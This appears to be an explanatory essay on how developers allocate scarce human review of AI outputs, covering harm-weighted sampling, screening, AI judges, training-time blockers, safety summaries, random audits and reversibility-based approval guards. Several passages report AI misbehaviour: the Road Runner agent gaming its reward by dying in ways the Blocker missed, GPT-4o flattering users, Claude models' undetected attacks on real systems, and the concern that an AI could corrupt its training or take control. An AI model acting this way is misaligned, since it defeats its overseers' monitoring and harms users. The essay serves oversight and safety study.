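Here p is a group's share of all cases, n is the number of reviews it gets, and s is the spread (standard deviation) of its outcomes. For a group that fails at rate f, s = √(f(1 − f)). The spread is zero when every case turns out the same way and highest, at 0.5, when half of them fail.

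Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that one more review in a group lowers the variance by (p · s)² / (n(n + 1)). The developer should therefore keep giving the next review to whichever group offers the largest reduction. This evens out the reductions until p · s / n is about the same in every group, so:

n ∝ p · s

This rule is Neyman allocation. In the example, p · s is 0.999 × 0.0995 = 0.0994 for ordinary conversations and 0.001 × 0.458 = 0.000458 for crises, so crises get 0.46% of the reviews, or about 46.

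The rule assigns only 46 reviews to crises because it is designed to estimate the average precisely, and crises hardly affect the average. Increasing crisis reviews from 10 to 46 lowers the variance by only about 1%.

The result changes once failures count according to the harm they do. If each failure in a group counts h times, the spread of the harm is h · s, and the rule becomes:

n ∝ p · h · s

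If a failure in a crisis counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the product for crises rises to 0.458, and crises get 0.458 / (0.458 + 0.0994) = 82% of the reviews, or about 8,200.

The true average harm per conversation is then 0.31, nearly all of it from crises. With ten crisis reviews, the estimate has a standard error of 0.14, almost half the true value. With 46 reviews, the standard error falls to 0.07. With 8,200, it falls to 0.006, but the developer then knows the ordinary failure rate less precisely, with a standard error of 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.10.

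### How far the answer depends on guesses

The developer has to choose the harm weight and guess the failure rates before reviewing anything. The table shows how many of the 10,000 reviews go to crises under different assumptions, with the ordinary failure rate fixed at 1%.

| Weight of a crisis failure | If 3% of crises fail | If 30% fail | If 90% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 46 | 30 |
| 10 | 170 | 440 | 290 |
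| 100 | 1,500 | 3,200 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 6,300 | 8,200 | 7,500 |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 9,800 | 9,700 |

The weight affects the allocation much more than the failure rate does. With a weight of 1,000 and a failure rate of 30%, the allocation is 8,200 reviews. A tenfold reduction in the failure rate lowers it to 6,300, while the same reduction in the weight lowers it to 3,200. The two groups get equal numbers of reviews at a weight of about 217. No statistical method can supply the weight, because it expresses how bad one kind of failure is compared with another.

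A weight of 1,000 also almost exactly cancels the rarity of crises, so the split depends only on the two spreads. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) proves a general version of this for forecasting systems. When developers weight a rare class by its rarity, the best split no longer depends on how rare the class is. Developers often use this weighting by default, perhaps without noticing that they have chosen a harm weight.

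In the last column of the table, crises that fail 90% of the time get fewer reviews than crises that fail 30% of the time, and a group that always failed would get none. This is because the rule is designed for measurement, and a group with predictable outcomes needs little of it. Someone who wants to find failures in order to fix them should send each review where the chance of failure times the harm is greatest. In the example, that product is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 for a crisis and 0.01 for an ordinary conversation, so ordinary conversations would get reviews only after every crisis had been reviewed.

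A developer could quickly run out of crises to review. A million conversations contain only 1,000, so a developer with that much data could review them all and have 9,000 reviews left for ordinary conversations. Crisis reviews may also cost more, because they need a clinician and the conversations can be long. Morikawa and colleagues' version of the rule divides each group's number of reviews by √c, where c is the cost of one review in that group. If a crisis review costs four times as much as an ordinary one and the budget would pay for 10,000 ordinary reviews, the developer should buy about 2,260 crisis reviews and 980 ordinary ones. That is fewer crisis reviews than if the costs were equal, but their share of the spending rises to 90%.

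Developers can replace guesses about each group's spread with estimates from a small pilot, but the pilot can miss rare failures. If a group fails 1% of the time, a pilot of 20 cases will contain no failures 82% of the time. Its measured spread is then zero, and the rule gives it no more reviews. Morikawa and colleagues tested this problem on online comments, using reviews to measure how often a classifier made mistakes. With 2,000 reviews to allocate, the ideal rule gave 703 to the fifth of comments on which the classifier was least confident. A method that used the pilot's figures without allowing for their uncertainty gave that group 1,506, and its mean squared error was 34 times the ideal rule's. Dividing the reviews equally between groups was 21% worse than the ideal rule. Their own method, which treats each spread as uncertain and keeps sampling groups whose spread is poorly known,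 came within 8% of the ideal rule.

They also warn that a rule aimed at one average can neglect small groups that matter for safety, and recommend a minimum number of reviews for each group. Equal division and a fixed minimum are crude, but under either one, crises still get reviewed even if the first 20 happen to go well.

### Finding the cases worth reviewing

None of this helps unless the developer can tell which conversations are crises before an expert reads them. The best evidence that screening can direct expert attention well comes from breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk, then one radiologist read those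 at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the other arm. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were less common in the AI arm (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance.

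The AI system also gave radiologists decision support, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from dividing their time differently. At least one person still read every mammogram. A chatbot company that has people review only the conversations a classifier flags goes much further than MASAI did, because no one reads the rest.

False alarms would also use up most of the reviews. If the classifier had 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 710 of 8,200 flagged conversations reviewed would be crises.

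OpenAI uses screening followed by review in ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which lets users name an adult whom the company may alert. OpenAI says that when automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, a small team of trained people assesses the situation before any alert goes out. The company aims to finish each review in under an hour, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The reviewers can stop false alarms, but they don't see cases that the monitoring misses.

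When reviewers' time is fixed, sending them selected cases can catch more problems than spreading their attention across everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which this targeting improved detection by about 15% at the same false-alarm rate of 1%.

Reviewers can also select cases by the model's own uncertainty. In the experiment with online comments, the classifier mislabeled 31% of the comments in its least confident fifth and 2% in its most confident fifth. But reviewing only the uncertain cases misses confident mistakes. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions that combine text and images. All eight were overconfident on average, by almost 60 percentage points in the worst case. They therefore use confidence only to sort answers into groups, then review a random sample from every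 group, including the most confident. The resulting accuracy estimate is valid even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, because it relies on the random sampling.

Sorting by uncertainty helps only modestly when the target is an ordinary average. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), using a small model's uncertainty to guide the testing of a larger one reduced mean squared error to about 84% of its value under random sampling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that dividing human reviews unevenly between groups reduces the number needed by at most 12.9% in its examples. These reductions are useful, but the harm weight changes the allocation far more.

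AI judges don't always save human work, because people must first measure the judge's error rates. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate a judge with the number needed to check the answers directly. The judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 model pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly, because it accepted too many wrong answers. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could be correct most of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

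### Conflicts between a chatbot and its reward model

Disagreement between two models can also show where feedback is needed. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called SHF-CAS (selective human-in-the-loop feedback via conflict-aware sampling). The method looks for replies that the reward model scores highly but the original chatbot would be unlikely to give, or the reverse.

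The chatbot first writes several replies to each prompt, eight in the main tests. Each reply then gets a conflict score:

conflict = | (r − mean of r) / (spread of r) − (ℓ − mean of ℓ) / (spread of ℓ) |

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, and ℓ is the log-probability the chatbot assigns to it. Each is measured in standard deviations from its mean over replies to the same prompt, which puts the two on one scale. A reply that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in reward and 1 below average in log-probability has a conflict score of 2.5.

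The method also compares how the two models rank the replies. If the rankings differ enough and the mean conflict exceeds a threshold, the prompt and its replies go to human reviewers, up to a fixed budget. Developers retrain the reward model on the reviewers' judgments, then use it to train the chatbot.

In the safety experiment, the chatbot had learned from examples of seven kinds of harm and the reward model from eight, with one kind in common, so each had gaps that the other might fill. A second experiment was about helpfulness. The table shows the results at the threshold that worked best for SHF-CAS on each task.

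| Additional feedback | Harm score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| On random replies, from a reward model | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| On random replies, from GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| On high-conflict replies, from a reward model | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| On high-conflict replies, from GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Feedback on high-conflict replies helped more than the same amount of feedback on random ones. A stronger reward model or GPT-4o gave the feedback in place of human reviewers, and the same reward model graded the final chatbots. The runs with GPT-4o's feedback are the better test because the feedback and the grades came from different models, and they show a similar gain.

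Random selection's harm score improved from 2.27 to −0.64 when it sent fewer replies for review. Raising the threshold also sends fewer replies, and the researchers take the better scores at high thresholds as evidence that the most extreme conflicts matter most. But conflict can't explain the improvement under random selection, so something else, perhaps chance variation between training runs, must also have affected the scores.

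The conflict score also does not measure stakes. Unless the developer adds a harm weight, a disagreement about a lasagne recipe can rank above one about suicide. A more serious weakness is that the two models can agree and both be wrong. If the chatbot readily gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, the score shows no conflict, so nobody reviews the reply. Liu and colleagues consider agreement low-risk because they assume the original chatbot is strong, but that assumption is least safe in unusual situations that neither model learned about.

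### Blocking catastrophes during training

Reviewers can also step in before harm happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning to play three Atari games. They defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every move, blocked any that would cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

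The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but many deaths remained. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level and score more points, so it kept finding ways to die that the Blocker did not recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, the agent learned after 16 million frames to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 human labels, and the retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths, which may be a larger improvement than hours of additional watching would have produced.

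When nobody blocked the agent, it kept causing catastrophes even though it lost many points for each one. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it no longer received the penalty, so it gradually forgot to stay away and went there again.

The experiment also gave a simple formula for the cost of human attention:

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

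For Pong, the human time required was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. A novice agent attempts catastrophic moves often, so the person soon sees enough examples. A trained agent attempts one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Supervising a safer system this way therefore takes more human time. Saunders and colleagues suggested several remedies, including agents that seek out catastrophes early and calling the person in only near danger. They added that an algorithm used to trigger those calls must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

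Later work in robotics followed the second suggestion. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the ThriftyDAgger method used novelty and risk to decide when a person should take over, and HIL-SERL stored people's corrections for the robot to learn from. In most such systems, the person still had to watch and decide when to intervene. UniIntervene++ instead uses a second AI agent, which learns alongside the robot, to decide when to intervene and to make the correction, with the person as a last resort.

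### Notes from earlier conversations

A reviewer or a chatbot that sees only the latest message may be unable to recognise a dangerous case. A question about medicine doses, for example, might look harmless unless you know that the user talked last week about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this, in which a specially trained model writes safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of possible self-harm or violence. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within one long conversation.

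OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains across several conversations were 39% and 52%, respectively. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

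That last test checked whether the summaries did any damage and found none. But a developer who judged the summaries by average preference would have seen no reason to introduce them, because crises are too rare to move that average.

The real gain is uncertain. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also ran the tests internally, on artificial conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistake in a summary could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary user as a danger to someone.

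### What targeted reviews miss

Every way of selecting cases reflects what its designers already consider dangerous. Tax audits show the drawback of this and how a few random checks help. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the US tax agency, the IRS, to simulate different ways of choosing 600 tax returns a year to audit, using records from 2006 to 2014. Random audits recovered $12.7 million in total, while audits of the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million. But the targeted audits produced an estimate of average underpayment across all taxpayers that was off by 16%.

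Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced that error to about 6% and still recovered $41.3 million. Importance sampling, which gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection, recovered $41.5 million and had almost no systematic error. However, its estimates varied about twice as much across trials as those from purely random audits.

Setting aside a small share of reviews for random conversations therefore helps protect against a misleading estimate, but it protects much less against a rare danger that nobody foresaw. If a developer sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews this way, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among them, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. For faults that rare, complaints from users and outside reports may be more useful than random reviews, as they were for Waymo's cars and school buses.

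More reviews can't settle a disagreement about values. If half of all psychiatrists would approve a certain kind of reply and half would not, the standard deviation of the ratings stays at its maximum of 0.5, so Neyman's rule keeps assigning reviews to that kind of reply. A thousand more ratings would measure the split precisely without showing which side is right. The money would be better spent on deciding what the chatbot should do, or on breaking the question into narrower ones, which helped clinicians agree in other studies.

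Ordinary conversations may also deserve more oversight, because small errors add up. In the example, the chatbot fails in 9,990 ordinary conversations and 300 crises out of a million conversations. Ordinary failures do more harm in total unless a crisis failure is at least 33 times as bad. New faults can also appear in ordinary conversations, as happened when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. If 8,200 of 10,000 reviews go to crises, the remaining 1,800 have an 83% chance of including a fault that affects one ordinary conversation in 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly include it.

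### Lowering the stakes

Developers can also make mistakes less harmful, so that catching them matters less. This is easiest for AI agents that act on files, accounts and websites. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sends irreversible or unfamiliar ones to people.

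Waghmare and Sufi (*Can You Undo It?*, 2026) tested a version of this idea. They sorted the actions of 536 software tools into five classes by how far someone could undo them, and built a guard that uses these classes to decide when to ask for approval. They then applied the guard to records of 2,158 agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard would have stopped that action for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. The guard would also have made nine additional requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. Because the sample included only 29 such attacks, the guard's true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

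People and models misjudge which actions are reversible. When one reviewer, working with AI assistance, approved ratings for 148 tools, only 75 matched the researchers' own. Whether an action can be undone also depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since. Even after a command is undone, its consequences may remain. For example, an agent that takes down a published document can't retrieve the copies strangers have already made.

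Approval steps protect people only if the person approving pays attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone is little evidence of inattention. In a more direct test by Anthropic, reported by Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse over time.

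These figures come from the company that sells the classifier, and the classifier still let through 116 dangerous commands. But the figures suggest that asking people about everything is a poor use of their attention. Nine approval requests in 1,209 runs would tire people far less, although they would expect dangerous requests only if a reasonable share of the nine were dangerous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. It also recommends adding known failures to the queue to measure how many of them reviewers catch, much like the probe trials in visual search.

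Faster correction is the other way to lower the stakes. If an agent makes ten harmful mistakes a day and its developer retrains it once a month, about 300 mistakes accumulate before each correction. Daily retraining would cut that to ten, and if nine in ten mistakes were also reversible, only one of the ten would do lasting damage. In Christiano's regret bound, reversibility lowers ρ, the damage one decision can do, and faster retraining lowers k, the number of decisions made before correction.

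Retraining helps only if someone has noticed the mistake. The earliest of the attacks that Claude models made on real systems went unnoticed for about seven months, and daily retraining would not have shortened that delay. *Low stakes alignment* adds the condition that the AI must not be able to corrupt its own training or take control from people before a correction arrives. In conversations with people in crisis, a chatbot can't take back a reply once someone has acted on it, so lowering the stakes means putting the person in touch with a human helper early, before any single reply matters that much.
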